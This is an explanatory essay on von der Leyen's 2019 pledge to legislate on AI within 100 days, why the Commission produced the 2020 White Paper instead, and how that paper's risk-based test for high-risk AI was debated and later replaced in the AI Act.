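# Ursula von der Leyen's 2019 promise to legislate on AI and the 2020 White Paper on Artificial Intelligence

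## What did von der Leyen promise on AI in July 2019?

On 16 July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, asked the European Parliament to elect her President of the European Commission. In the written programme she sent to its members that day, she promised to put forward legislation on artificial intelligence within her first 100 days in office. She took office on 1 December 2019. On 19 February 2020, her 81st day, the Commission published a White Paper on AI and invited comments on it. It proposed a law in April 2021.

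The Commission is the European Union's executive and, with few exceptions, the only body that can propose EU laws. The treaties give it this power because Commissioners are supposed to act for the Union as a whole and not for the governments that nominated them. A legislative proposal is a draft law, written in articles, which the Commission sends to the Parliament and to the Council, where the member states' ministers sit. Those two bodies amend the draft and must agree on a text before it becomes law, which often takes years. A white paper comes at an earlier stage, when the Commission sets out what it might do and asks for views, and it is not binding.

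The European Council, made up of the heads of state or government, picks a candidate for Commission President, and the Parliament then accepts or rejects that person by a majority of all its members. The Parliament's rules require the candidate to present political guidelines, roughly a manifesto for the five-year term, before the vote. In 2019 this was more than a formality, because many members resented that the heads of government had passed over the lead candidates whom the European parties had put forward in the May elections. Von der Leyen had two weeks between her nomination on 2 July and the vote. She won with 383 votes to 327, when she needed 374, according to INTA's *New European Commission to Focus on Green Deal and Online Liability Regime* (2019).

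### The wording

The promise is on page 13 of the guidelines, *A Union that strives for more* (2019), in a chapter on the digital age. Von der Leyen wrote that within 100 days of taking office she would "put forward legislation for a coordinated European approach" to the "human and ethical implications" of AI.

A Commission President cannot enact laws, so the most von der Leyen could promise was a legislative proposal by the deadline. On any ordinary reading, her word "legislation" did promise that. The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, read it the same way. Its leaked briefing for the incoming Commissioners, summarised in Eurosmart's *DG CONNECT's digital priorities addressed to Commissioners-elect Margarethe Vestager and Sylvie Goulard*, listed a "Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence" as a proposal for the first 100 days.

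The rest of the sentence is less definite. In EU usage "coordinated" often means that national governments line up their own policies, and a minimal law requiring them to do so would have fitted the phrase about as well as a single rulebook for the whole Union. "Human and ethical implications" is the language of ethics codes. She did not mention, for example, hiring programs that turn down women, cars that fail to brake or police cameras that recognise faces, so a lawyer asked to draft a law from the phrase would have to ask which implications she meant.

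The deadline was the only precise part of the promise, and it later changed. The Brussels Times' *German from Ixelles elected as President of the European Commission* (2019) gave 1 November as her starting date. The Parliament then rejected three of the proposed Commissioners, as Data Centre Review's *New GDPR-style regulation of AI planned in first 100 days* (2019) recounted, and her start was delayed by a month. Her 100 days ran from the day she took office, so the deadline moved from 8 February to 9 March 2020.

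In the next sentence of the guidelines, von der Leyen added that the legislation "should also look at" ways of turning big data into innovations that would make European societies and businesses richer. The promise therefore had an economic aim from the start. "Look at" is an odd verb for a law and better suits a strategy or a study. The wording is weak evidence, but it suggests that nobody had yet settled what kind of document this would be.

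The promise left the form and scope of the legislation open. Von der Leyen did not say whether it would be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which each state must turn into national law. She did not define AI, or say whether the rules would bind developers, businesses that use AI or public authorities. Her two sentences do not mention risk or the idea, central to the White Paper, of reserving binding rules for riskier uses. Her climate pledge, which had the same deadline, was more exact and named both a law and the target it would contain.

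In the autumn, Agence Europe's *Von der Leyen Commission's major projects* still found it unclear what the AI initiative would contain, beyond vague mentions of liability, algorithmic transparency and facial recognition. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons (2019) the day after von der Leyen took office, said that AI is an umbrella term for very different designs and applications, so any regulation would have to be technology-neutral.

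### The passage around the promise

The surrounding paragraphs are mostly about Europe catching up in technology. Von der Leyen conceded that it might be too late for Europe to build its own "hyperscalers", the giant cloud computing companies, but thought it could still achieve "technological sovereignty" in some critical areas. She called data and AI ingredients for innovation in fields from health to farming. She argued that Europe had to combine the wide use of data with high standards of privacy, security, safety and ethics to release that potential.

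As proof that this could work, she cited the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which had applied since May 2018. "We already achieved this" with the GDPR, she wrote, and many countries had followed. She did not write that the AI law should resemble the GDPR, but her AI promise comes straight after this passage, which suggests it, and newspapers immediately read it that way. By November she had made the link herself. Computing's *European Commission's new president promises GDPR-style legislation on AI* quotes her telling the Parliament that with the GDPR "we set the pattern for the world" and that Europe had to do the same with AI.

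Von der Leyen also promised to prioritise investment in AI through the EU's long-term budget and partnerships with private companies, but she gave no figure. The Commission had already pledged to raise public and private AI investment to €20 billion a year, as DataIQ's *European Commission chief plots GDPR-style laws for AI* noted.

Von der Leyen probably did not put much weight on the AI promise that day. She described the guidelines as a frame for common work and "not an exhaustive work programme". Her opening statement, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 16 July 2019* (2024), covers climate, wages, migration and the rule of law. It touches on digitalisation through the example of an Irish pensioner struggling with online banking, but does not mention AI.

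### What she inherited

Before von der Leyen made her promise, the previous Commission, under Jean-Claude Juncker, had published a strategy called "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" on 25 April 2018. It aimed to increase investment in AI and its use, prepare for changes in work and society, and secure a suitable ethical and legal framework. Draft conclusions of the Council of the EU (2019) list the strategy among the policy's founding texts. Two months after its publication, the heads of government asked the Commission to work out a plan with the member states. This became the Coordinated Plan of 7 December 2018, which a second set of draft conclusions from the Council of the EU (2019) cites. The plan covered joint investment, research, skills and data, and encouraged each country to write a national AI strategy. Neither document created legal duties for anyone who builds or uses AI.

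The ethical part of the strategy went to the High-Level Expert Group, a panel the Commission appointed in 2018 from universities, companies and civil society. Its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI came out in April 2019. "Trustworthy", as the Atlantic Council's *Von der Leyen, new Commission take aim at AI legislation* explains in its summary, meant that a system should be lawful, ethical and robust. The experts named four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system works and why it decided as it did) and turned them into seven requirements:

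- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed choices about a system, supervise it and overrule it.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** it is accurate and reliable, withstands attack and has a fallback when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** it protects personal data, and its makers control the quality of the data and access to them.
- **Transparency:** others can trace and explain its decisions, and people know that they are dealing with a machine.
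- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people of all ages and abilities.
- **Social and environmental wellbeing:** its makers consider its effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- **Accountability:** outsiders can audit it, somebody answers for it, and those it harms can obtain redress.

These requirements were voluntary. The experts also largely set aside lawfulness, the first of their three components, and took existing law as given. Some of that law already applied to AI, and the outgoing European Commission wrote in 2019 that data protection law was becoming part of the "regulatory floor" for AI, among other fields. But there was no law about AI as such, and von der Leyen promised one.

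### Where the promise came from

In the guidelines, von der Leyen credited both her discussions with the Parliament's political groups and the European Council's Strategic Agenda, the priorities that the heads of government had agreed on 20 June 2019. *A New Strategic Agenda 2019–2024* (2019) mentions AI in only one sentence, which says the EU must work on "all aspects" of the digital revolution and AI and lists regulation fifth of six, between data and investment. The heads of government gave her a mandate to deal with AI, but they did not ask for an AI law or set a date.

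The talks with the political groups are better documented. On 15 July, the day before the vote, von der Leyen sent letters to the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal group Renew Europe answering their written requests, according to Agence Europe's *Mrs von der Leyen gives herself means to gather a pro-European majority*. The Parliament Magazine's *Von der Leyen offers groups concessions ahead of key Parliament vote* shows that this correspondence already contained the AI promise and its deadline, so she used the promise in writing to win votes.

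It is unclear whether either group had asked for the promise on AI. The phrases the magazine quotes from the letters, on AI, trade agreements and the rule of law, recur almost word for word in the guidelines. She may have copied concessions from the letters into her programme, or sent the groups extracts from a programme she had already drafted. The groups' later statements do not settle this. The S&D Group (2019) told her in September that the guidelines reflected its demands, but it meant the programme as a whole. According to EU Reporter's *Ursula von der Leyen has a clear mandate to #RenewEurope*, Renew Europe had made its support conditional on an ambitious agenda that included "digitalization", which covers much more than an AI law. The ballot was secret, so nobody can say whether the promise changed any votes.

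German Chancellor Angela Merkel, in whose government von der Leyen had served as defence minister since 2013, called for AI rules before von der Leyen did. At the G20 summit in Osaka on 28 June 2019, Merkel said it would be "the job of the next Commission" to deliver regulation similar to the GDPR, making clear that AI serves humanity (EPIC, *At G-20, Merkel Calls for Comprehensive AI Regulation*, 2019). According to the German Federal Government's *Important signals on trade, digitalisation and climate protection*, she added that the rules must "also curb risks". Four days later the heads of government nominated von der Leyen, and two weeks after that her promise was in print.

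Von der Leyen may have taken the idea from Merkel, though no document shows this. The two women belonged to the same party and cabinet, and Merkel had addressed her demand to the office that von der Leyen was about to seek. But there were other possible sources. Politico's report that week, which Leonhard (2019) reposted in *The European Commission takes aim at AI*, described von der Leyen as having "joined" national governments and EU digital officials who already wanted hard rules. The German government was also divided. At the end of May, the economics ministry, the BMWi (2019), had written in a paper on online platforms that the EU should keep observing the market before considering regulating algorithms.

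The Commission's own staff are at least as plausible a source. In *The new chief of the European Commission's Digital agenda*, Eurosmart, a trade association for the digital security industry, compared the guidelines with DG CONNECT's recent recommendations and found that they agreed on AI investment and much else in the digital chapter. It also noted that the Expert Group had already done preparatory work on AI ethics. A candidate with two weeks to write a programme would naturally borrow from the department that had been working on the subject. This is also an inference, but I think it needs fewer assumptions than the Merkel theory.

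### First reactions

Commentators in 2019 mostly accepted that the new Commission should address AI, but worried about how von der Leyen would do it. In *How the Next European Commission Should Tackle AI*, Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, welcomed the priority given to AI and the promise of investment. But she feared that Europe would "regulate first" and end up with a framework that slowed AI down, and she urged the Commission not to turn ethical guidelines into legal requirements. For example, she argued that extending the GDPR's duty to explain automated decisions to cases without personal data would run into a trade-off between accuracy and transparency in algorithms. She gave no evidence for that trade-off, which is sharper for some kinds of system than for others. She proposed sector-specific rules and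 codes of conduct instead.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil liberties groups, objected to the timetable rather than to regulation itself. Six days after the vote, EDRi wrote in *Von der Leyen* (2019) that it was "difficult to foresee" how the Commission could fit its internal preparations, a public consultation and the consultation between its departments into 100 days and still produce a meaningful law, even with the Expert Group's work to build on. The history of the GDPR, which von der Leyen held up as a model, supports EDRi's doubt. The Commission began consulting on what became the GDPR in 2009 and published its draft in January 2012.

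## Why did the first 100 days produce a White Paper and not a law?

When von der Leyen took office, the Commission had no draft AI law and too little time to prepare one under its own rules. That is probably why it published a White Paper instead, though this is an inference from dates and documents. The Commissioner in charge only came close to giving this reason.

The commitment to legislation began to weaken within two months of the promise. On 10 September 2019 von der Leyen sent each nominee for Commissioner a mission letter with written instructions. She gave the lead on AI to Margrethe Vestager, a Danish liberal who had run EU competition policy since 2014 and would now also oversee digital policy as Executive Vice-President. *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence?*, a notice from the think tank Bruegel for a discussion with Vestager, quotes her instruction for the first 100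 days: "you will coordinate the work on a European approach on artificial intelligence". Taken literally, this required Vestager only to coordinate work by the deadline, not to finish any of it.

Thierry Breton, who became Internal Market Commissioner after the Parliament rejected Sylvie Goulard, was to "lead the work on a coordinated European approach", according to Alzheimer Europe's *Thierry Breton has been confirmed by MEPs as the European Commissioner-designate*. Only the instructions to Didier Reynders, the Justice Commissioner, still mentioned the promised law. In *Mission letter*, von der Leyen (2019) wrote that he should "contribute to the legislation on a coordinated approach" to AI's human and ethical implications. His letter dates from 1 December, when she sent all 26 Commissioners revised versions, as Agence Europe's *Update of mission letters of European Commissioners* reports.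 The wording already differed in October, when cep's *Von der Leyen's tasks for the new EU Commission* (2019) set the two versions side by side.

This might have been a quiet retreat, since the word remained only in the letter to Reynders, the Commissioner with the smallest part in the work. It might equally have been careless drafting, with somebody pasting the phrase from the guidelines into one letter and shortening it in another. If von der Leyen had decided against a law, she would presumably have corrected Reynders's letter when she revised it in December.

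### Vestager before the Parliament

Nominees answer written questions from the Parliament before their hearings. In *Answers from Executive Vice President Designate Margrethe Vestager to EP's written questions*, Vestager announced "proposals developing the European approach for Artificial Intelligence" within 100 days. "Proposals" could mean a draft law or merely suggestions. She also wrote that the subject was so complex that it required "a wide and thorough consultation of all stakeholders", including the organisations then testing the Expert Group's ethics guidelines.

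At Vestager's hearing on 8 October, members of the Parliament asked whether legislation within 100 days was over-ambitious. "We are in a hurry", she replied, according to Edelman, a public relations firm. *Vestager promises Europe will go its own way on artificial intelligence rules* (Science|Business, 2019) reported that she also promised to be "very careful not to over-regulate" and said that the Commission needed to hear from many businesses but had to act fast. She neither confirmed that a draft law was coming nor withdrew the promise of one. At the end of the month, Cunningham (2019), a public affairs manager in Brussels, still expected a legislative proposal by the deadline.

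Agence Europe was more sceptical. It wrote that October that the hearings had disclosed little, which it took as confirming rumours of a "relatively hollow" initiative. It had also seen an information document from DG CONNECT about an "action plan" for research investment, infrastructure and updates to the Coordinated Plan. The rumours are weak evidence, and DG CONNECT had listed a "Regulatory Framework" in its earlier briefing. But spending money and updating an existing plan would not have required a law.

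People outside the Commission knew by 19 December that it was planning a White Paper. In a letter that day, *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019), the consumer organisation BEUC wrote to Vestager, Breton and Reynders about the "upcoming White paper" and reminded them that von der Leyen had promised legislation.

### The leaked draft

In mid-January 2020 the news site EURACTIV obtained a draft of the White Paper. Stolton, in *EU Commission Mulls Facial Recognition Ban In AI 'White Paper'*, described five options for regulation:

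1. a voluntary label for developers who chose to meet requirements for trustworthy AI, which would then bind them;
2. special rules for public authorities, similar to a Canadian directive on automated decisions, and for facial recognition;
3. binding requirements for high-risk applications only;
4. amendments to existing laws on product safety and liability;
5. a system of supervision by national authorities.

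The Commission leaned towards a combination of the third, fourth and fifth options. Gasparotti and Harta (2020), in *European Strategy on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the German think tank cep, treated the first three as the real alternatives and the other two as additions to any of them. They saw a good case for the second option, since public authorities can interfere with people's rights far more than companies can, and an authority would know for certain that the rules applied to it. They also noted that, for the third option, the Commission had not worked out the requirements for high-risk AI, beyond suggesting that they might cover transparency and accountability.

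The press paid most attention to a passage under the second option, in which the Commission raised the possibility of banning the use of facial recognition in public places by private companies and public bodies for a period such as three to five years. It would use the time to find ways to assess the technology's effects and manage its risks. Stolton pointed out that a ban could have disrupted Germany's plan to install automatic facial recognition at 134 railway stations and 14 airports, and French plans for a legal framework for such cameras.

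The headlines made the ban sound more likely than it was. It was part of an option that the Commission did not favour, and the draft itself included the objection that a ban might hold back the technology's development in Europe. Gasparotti and Harta concluded that the Commission was discouraging a ban and preferred to apply the GDPR fully. The Commission was also considering exceptions for research and security. Depending on its scope, the security exception could have let the police keep using facial recognition, the use that worries civil liberties groups most.

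Members of the Parliament disagreed about a moratorium at the end of January. According to Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans*, the French liberal Stéphane Séjourné supported it, the German Christian Democrat Axel Voss opposed it, and Vestager told them the Commission had not decided.

The final version of the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) dropped the ban. Instead, the Commission said it would launch a "broad European debate" on the circumstances, "if any", that might justify remote biometric identification in public places. This technology identifies people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database. The words "if any" left a ban possible. For the time being, the Commission relied on existing data protection law, which requires such uses to be justified, proportionate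 and subject to safeguards.

Critics called this a retreat. Diego Naranjo of European Digital Rights, quoted in Statewatch's *EU backtracks on plans to ban facial recognition*, said the EU urgently needed to prevent the deployment of mass surveillance technologies whose effects nobody fully understood. Vestager offered the promised debate in response.

Gasparotti and Harta accepted that facial recognition raises harder fundamental rights questions than most AI, but argued against a complete ban because it could stunt European developers in a market that foreign companies already dominated. The exception for research would have partly addressed that concern, although a company that cannot sell at home for five years has little reason to do its research there.

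Some evidence supported the argument that existing law was enough. Sweden's data protection authority had fined a municipality €20,000 because a school used facial recognition to record attendance. But the authority stepped in only after the school had scanned its pupils. Data protection law also lets governments authorise biometric identification by statute for reasons of substantial public interest, so it offered limited protection against a government that wanted to use facial recognition. I think Naranjo had the better argument on that point, at least for a pause on use by the state.

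### Why there was no draft law

In the White Paper, the Commission did not commit to legislating. The introduction repeated von der Leyen's phrase "coordinated European approach" but left out the word "legislation" that had come before it. Fifteen pages later, the Commission concluded that new legislation specifically on AI "may be needed". In the week of publication, Agence Europe's *Commission is finalising its proposals on artificial intelligence and data* also softened the promise, describing it as a commitment to present "a strategy".

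Von der Leyen's promise to put forward AI legislation in her first 100 days was hard to reconcile with her requirement, set out in the mission letters, that Commissioners' proposals be "evidence based, widely consulted upon and subject to an impact assessment". An impact assessment studies the possible options and their costs and effects. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal but independent panel, reviews it before the Commission adopts a major proposal. Mondaq's *Commissioner Vestager's Mission Letter* confirms that Vestager's letter included this requirement.

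The consultation on the White Paper was due to run for 90 days, from 19 February to 19 May 2020. If the Commission had opened a consultation of the same length on the day it took office, it would have closed on 29 February. The Commission would then have had nine of its first 100 days left to read the replies, finish the impact assessment, get it past the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, settle differences between departments and adopt a draft law.

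Vestager's remark about "wide and thorough consultation" is the closest thing to an official explanation, but she did not write that consultation ruled out a law by the deadline. The remark also looks like a stock phrase, because she used almost the same sentence about the Digital Services Act, a planned law on online platforms that had no 100-day deadline.

The rule also had exceptions. On 4 March 2020 the Commission proposed the European Climate Law without a dedicated impact assessment, relying largely on analysis it had published in 2018. It could have tried something similar with AI, perhaps by presenting the Expert Group's work as its consultation. In the second half of 2019, more than 350 organisations had tested the group's checklist for companies.

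But the climate law had a simple central target, climate neutrality by 2050, and years of modelling behind it. The Commission had much less to work with on AI. Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs* reports that in 2018 Viola, the head of DG CONNECT, told the Parliament that his staff were not preparing AI legislation under Juncker. The Expert Group did not expect to finish revising its guidelines until June 2020. The leaked draft shows that six weeks into the new term the Commission had not yet decided what it would require of high-risk AI. Even without the rules on consultation, it would have had trouble writing a serious law by March.

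### From the White Paper to a draft law

The Commission had scheduled a law before it published the White Paper. Its work programme for 2020, adopted on 29 January, listed the White Paper as a non-legislative item for the first quarter and a legislative follow-up, with an impact assessment, for the fourth. Three weeks later, the White Paper said that new legislation "may be needed". This tentative wording was partly a formality, because a consultation would have looked pointless if the Commission had already announced the answer.

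In its account of its first 100 days, published on 6 March with a statement by von der Leyen, the Commission promised AI proposals "by the end of the year" but did not claim that she had kept her original promise. It then extended the consultation to 14 June because of the pandemic. In her State of the Union speech on 16 September 2020, von der Leyen renewed the promise with a later date, telling the Parliament that the Commission would propose a law on AI the following year.

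The impact assessment was slow. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the first version a negative opinion in December 2020 and approved a revised one in March 2021. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

In the memorandum accompanying the draft, the Commission states that the proposal "delivers on the political commitment" in von der Leyen's guidelines. It describes that commitment as one to "put forward legislation", a word missing from the White Paper's introduction, but this time leaves out the 100 days. In *Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*, Vestager presented the draft as "the result of three years of work" that had begun with the 2018 AI strategy.

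### Did von der Leyen keep the promise?

Von der Leyen had promised action within 100 days on several subjects, including AI. The table counts the day she took office as day 1.

| Promise | What the Commission did by day 100 | Date of the draft law |
|---|---|---|
| A European Green Deal, including a climate law | Presented the plan on day 11 and the draft law on day 95 | 4 March 2020 |
| A legal instrument for fair minimum wages | Began consulting employers and unions on day 45 | 28 October 2020 |
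| Binding measures on pay transparency | Published a gender equality strategy and opened a consultation on day 96 | 4 March 2021 |
| Legislation on AI | Published the White Paper on day 81 | 21 April 2021 |

Only the climate promise produced a draft law within 100 days, and the AI draft took the longest. The Commission had a better reason for missing the deadline on minimum wages than on AI, because the EU treaties require it to consult employers and unions in two stages before it proposes social legislation. On AI it was bound only by its own rules. Von der Leyen seems to have set the same deadline for very different tasks without checking how long each would take.

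On a strict reading, von der Leyen broke her promise, because the Commission put forward its draft law 408 days after the deadline of 9 March 2020. In the week the White Paper appeared, Inside Privacy (2020), a blog by lawyers at Covington, noted that she had promised legislative proposals but that the new papers did not set out a comprehensive legal framework.

The strict reading of the promise, which counts only a draft law, is the fairer one for judging whether von der Leyen met her deadline. She had promised legislation, her own digital department had understood her to mean it, and the climate law showed that she could produce a draft on time when one was ready. A looser reading counts any formal step towards a law and would make her 19 days early, because the White Paper contained a fairly detailed outline of possible rules and a law was already in the work programme. But that reading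 stretches her words a long way. She kept the rest of the promise 13 months after the deadline.

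## How did the White Paper decide which AI to regulate?

The Commission wanted binding new rules only for high-risk AI. Under its proposal, an application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky.

The second half of the White Paper, "An ecosystem of trust", outlines these rules. The first half, "An ecosystem of excellence", covers investment and skills. In it, the European Commission planned research and testing centres, university networks and help for smaller firms, including a €100 million pilot fund for AI and blockchain companies.

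The second half of the White Paper opens with the Commission's worries about AI, which included physical harm, as when a self-driving car misreads an object on the road, and harms such as lost privacy or discrimination in hiring. EU law already dealt with much of this, but it had gaps. General product safety law applied to goods and not to services. It also covered mainly the risks present at the time of sale, although an update or further learning can change how a system behaves later. People harmed by an opaque system might never get the evidence to prove it.

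### The two cumulative criteria

The first criterion was the sector. A future law would contain an exhaustive list of sectors where significant risks were expected, and the Commission would review the list periodically. The White Paper gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. According to a footnote, these parts could include asylum, migration, border controls, the judiciary, social security and employment services.

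Under the second criterion, AI in a listed sector also had to be used in a way that made significant risks likely. The Commission suggested judging this by the effect on people and companies. A use might qualify if it had legal or "similarly significant" effects on someone's rights, if it could cause injury, death or significant damage, or if people could not reasonably avoid its effects.

The sector list would keep the law narrow and fairly predictable, since the owner of a clothes shop could check it and see that retail was not on it. The second criterion would exempt harmless software used in hospitals and power stations.

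The Commission then made exceptions. It would treat AI for recruitment, or for decisions that affect workers' rights, as high-risk in every sector. It would do the same for remote biometric identification and "other intrusive surveillance technologies", and it might add some uses that affect consumers.

The Commission gives a hospital's appointment system as an example of an application that fails the test. Healthcare is a listed sector, but a booking fault will not normally do serious harm. The system could pass the test if it also decided which patients were urgent, because a wrong ranking might delay treatment for a stroke. A tool that looks for tumours in scans meets both criteria, because it is used in healthcare and a missed tumour can kill.

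A supermarket chain's program for filtering job applications would fail the first criterion, because retail is not among the example sectors. It would still be high-risk because of the exception for recruitment.

The White Paper made no such exception for a program that scores would-be tenants for private landlords. The program can keep someone out of a home, repeatedly if many landlords use it, so it plainly meets the second criterion. But housing was not among the Commission's example sectors. Unless the final list included it, the new requirements would not apply to the program, however much harm it did. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply, but the Commission had explained that opaque AI makes such laws harder to enforce.

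The Commission seems to have overlooked this gap in one of its own examples. Banking was also missing from its example sectors, yet it used the rejection of a credit card application to illustrate how people should oversee high-risk AI. Perhaps it meant to include finance, or perhaps nobody had checked the example against the test.

### How the definition changed after the leak

The draft that leaked in January 2020 already combined a list of sectors with a definition of risky use. According to Eurosmart's *AI*, the definition covered applications that could "produce legal effects" or pose a risk of injury, death or "significant material damage". The final version also covers immaterial damage, effects as significant as legal ones, and effects that people cannot avoid. Eurosmart's summary does not include the exceptions for recruitment and biometric identification, so the Commission may have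 added them in the last few weeks before publication.

The leaked draft named the police and the judiciary as examples of sensitive sectors. Science|Business' *European Commission white paper will consider mandatory testing for 'high-risk' AI* described a later draft that still included policing. The footnote in the final paper names the judiciary but not the police. The Commission wrote only that the public sector "could include" the areas it named, so the omission may mean little. Still, a program that predicts who will commit a crime was clearly in a listed sector under the leaked draft, but no longer clearly in one under the final paper.

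### What high-risk AI would have to do

The Commission proposed six types of requirement for high-risk applications:

- **Training data:** developers use data that cover dangerous situations and represent, for example, both sexes and different ethnic groups well enough to prevent unlawful discrimination.
- **Records:** they document the data and the programming, and sometimes keep the data themselves, so that an authority can trace a bad decision.
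- **Information:** buyers learn what the system is for and how accurate it is, and people know when they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Robustness and accuracy:** the system copes with errors and attacks, and its results are reproducible.
- **Human oversight:** the form depends on the use. An official might have to confirm every refusal of social benefits, while a driverless car might need a stop button.
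- **Remote biometric identification:** specific requirements would apply, but the Commission gave no details and left the common safeguards to its planned public debate.

Much of this list comes from the Expert Group's seven voluntary requirements, although it has no counterpart to the one on social and environmental wellbeing. Three of the six types address transparency, traceability and human oversight. Organisations that tested the group's checklist had reported that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover these subjects.

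Each duty would fall on whoever could best deal with the risk. A developer controls the training data, for instance, but has less influence over what a hospital does with the finished system.

High-risk AI would also need a conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that it meets the requirements. The EU already requires this for many products, such as medical devices. The check could involve testing, inspection or certification, and assessors might examine the algorithm and its training data. Independent bodies chosen by the member states could carry it out. The Commission recognised that it would be hard to verify in advance that users will get proper information, and that a system that keeps learning may need repeated checks. National authorities would therefore keep monitoring systems after their sale.

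These rules would apply to any company offering AI in the EU, wherever it was based. An American supplier could have its system assessed in the EU or, if the EU and the US had agreed to recognise each other's assessments, in the US. If a system failed its assessment because of its training data, the Commission suggested that the supplier might retrain it "in the EU". This was an odd suggestion, because the quality of a data set does not depend on where the system is trained.

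For AI that was not high-risk, the Commission kept the leaked draft's idea of a voluntary label, which companies would earn by meeting the requirements for high-risk AI or similar ones. Gasparotti and Harta, who had examined the draft, doubted that the label would work without uniform standards. They wrote that companies rarely used the certificates available under the GDPR because national authorities set different conditions for them.

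### Where the risk levels came from

In June 2019, three weeks before von der Leyen's promise, the High-Level Expert Group had already recommended the risk-based approach in its policy recommendations. It advised the Commission to distinguish several classes of risk and regulate more strictly as the risk rose, and it recommended precaution for unacceptable risks. *The Regulation of AI*, by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, recounts that the group also warned against one-size-fits-all rules for low-risk AI, partly because many applications were still at an early stage.

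The German Data Ethics Commission (2019), a panel that the German government had set up in July 2018, worked out a more detailed scheme that October. It sorted algorithmic systems, of which AI is only one kind, into five levels by their potential for harm:

1. Systems with little or no potential for harm, such as the software in a drinks machine, need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm, such as an online shop's changing prices, need measures such as transparency duties.
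3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm, such as prices tailored to each customer, may also need approval in advance.
4. Systems with serious potential for harm, such as credit scoring by a company with a near-monopoly, may need constant supervision.
5. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm, such as autonomous lethal weapons, call for a complete or partial ban.

CPO Magazine noted that the vast majority of algorithms would be at level 1 and very few at level 5. Fortune (2019) reported that the panel wanted the EU to legislate based on its recommendations.

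The European Commission summarised this scheme in one sentence of the White Paper, as an example of national plans that might fragment the single market. It did not explain why it preferred two levels. Two levels are simpler and leave fewer boundaries for companies and authorities to argue over.

But having only two levels left gaps at both ends of the scale. The White Paper had no level for AI that should be banned, so the most a dangerous system would face was a set of requirements and an inspection. It also had no level for AI that needs only one small duty. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine was among the requirements for high-risk AI, so the new rules would not have stopped an online shop's chatbot from posing as a human. A company just above the line between the two levels would also have had a strong incentive to argue that it was below, since that would free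 it from all the new requirements. With five levels, a company that succeeds in arguing that it belongs one level lower still has some duties.

### The objections

Gasparotti and Harta saw this problem in the leaked draft. Unless the law defined high risk precisely, they wrote, companies would have an incentive to play down the risks of their products. In a policy brief for cep, Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann (2020) objected that the Commission had not explained in the final paper when a risk was "significant", or who would decide whether an application was high-risk. They also thought that a legal effect, such as that of a parking fine, should not be enough on its own.

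National authorities could correct wrong classifications later, but they might not learn of a mistake until somebody complained, because a company that wrongly classified its AI as not high-risk would also skip the prior conformity assessment. The Commission could still have argued that the sector list, at least, was clear. The three analysts nevertheless supported the approach as a whole, because strict rules for low-risk AI might be disproportionate.

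Civil liberties groups objected to the approach itself. European Digital Rights called for bans on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing. Better training data and a human supervisor can make face recognition more accurate, but they do not address the objection that the police should not be tracking everyone in a square at all. The Commission's answer was to rely on data protection law and hold a public debate, which did nothing about predictive policing. The groups had the stronger argument, and the Commission included several bans in its draft law 14 months later.

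Industry worried instead that the rules would be too strict. Achim Berg, president of the digital association Bitkom, had said of Germany's five-level scheme that people needed to understand algorithms better, "not their prohibition". Gasparotti, Harta and Hoffmann argued that a European start-up would bear the cost of strict rules from the beginning, while an American one could grow at home first and comply later. They thought that limiting the rules to high-risk AI reduced this disadvantage. This is the best reply to the objection, provided the high-risk category stays small.

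*An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper* (2020), by the Irish think tank IIEA, complained instead that the Commission offered no way to judge AI where some harm to people may be inevitable, as in emergency medicine or self-driving cars. Hospitals might then be slow to adopt a system that was safer than their doctors. This is a weakness, because the two criteria measure the harm an application might do without comparing it to the harm people already do without the application.

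The member states also disagreed about how much AI to treat as high-risk. In October 2020, 14 governments, including those of Denmark, France and Poland, asked the Commission to rely more on voluntary measures and to keep the high-risk category from growing too large. Germany, which did not join them, had argued in its comments on the White Paper that the sector test would exclude some dangerous uses from the start.

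### The consultation

The European Commission received more than 1,250 contributions from all over the world before the consultation closed on 14 June 2020, according to Wahl (2020), in *Commission*. Of these, 1,215 were replies to an online questionnaire.

In its summary, the Commission reported that 42% of respondents wanted a new law on AI, 33% thought existing laws might need changes, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. Opinion was less clear on limiting compulsory requirements to high-risk AI, which 43% supported and 30% doubted. Fewer than four in ten respondents answered the question on the Commission's definition of high risk, and 59% of those who did supported it. On remote biometric identification in public places, 28% wanted a general ban.

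Few respondents wanted the Commission to leave the law unchanged, but its method for deciding which AI to regulate had much less support than the idea of legislating. The figures do not measure European public opinion, because respondents were self-selected and included hundreds of businesses and associations.

### What became of the test

The Commission dropped the sector test before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. A leaked draft from January 2021, which Tech Monitor described, already included bans.

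| | White Paper, 2020 | Draft law, April 2021 | AI Act, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Two | Four | Four, and separate rules for general-purpose models |
| What makes AI high-risk | A listed sector and a risky use, or an exception | A safety role in certain products, or a place on a list of uses | The same, with a way out for listed systems that pose no significant risk |
| Prohibited practices | None | Four | Nine |
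| AI below the high-risk line | Voluntary label | Voluntary codes of conduct, and transparency duties for some systems such as chatbots | Largely the same |

The main requirements survived and still apply to foreign suppliers. The prior conformity assessment also survived, but it is weaker because companies can assess most of the listed uses themselves.

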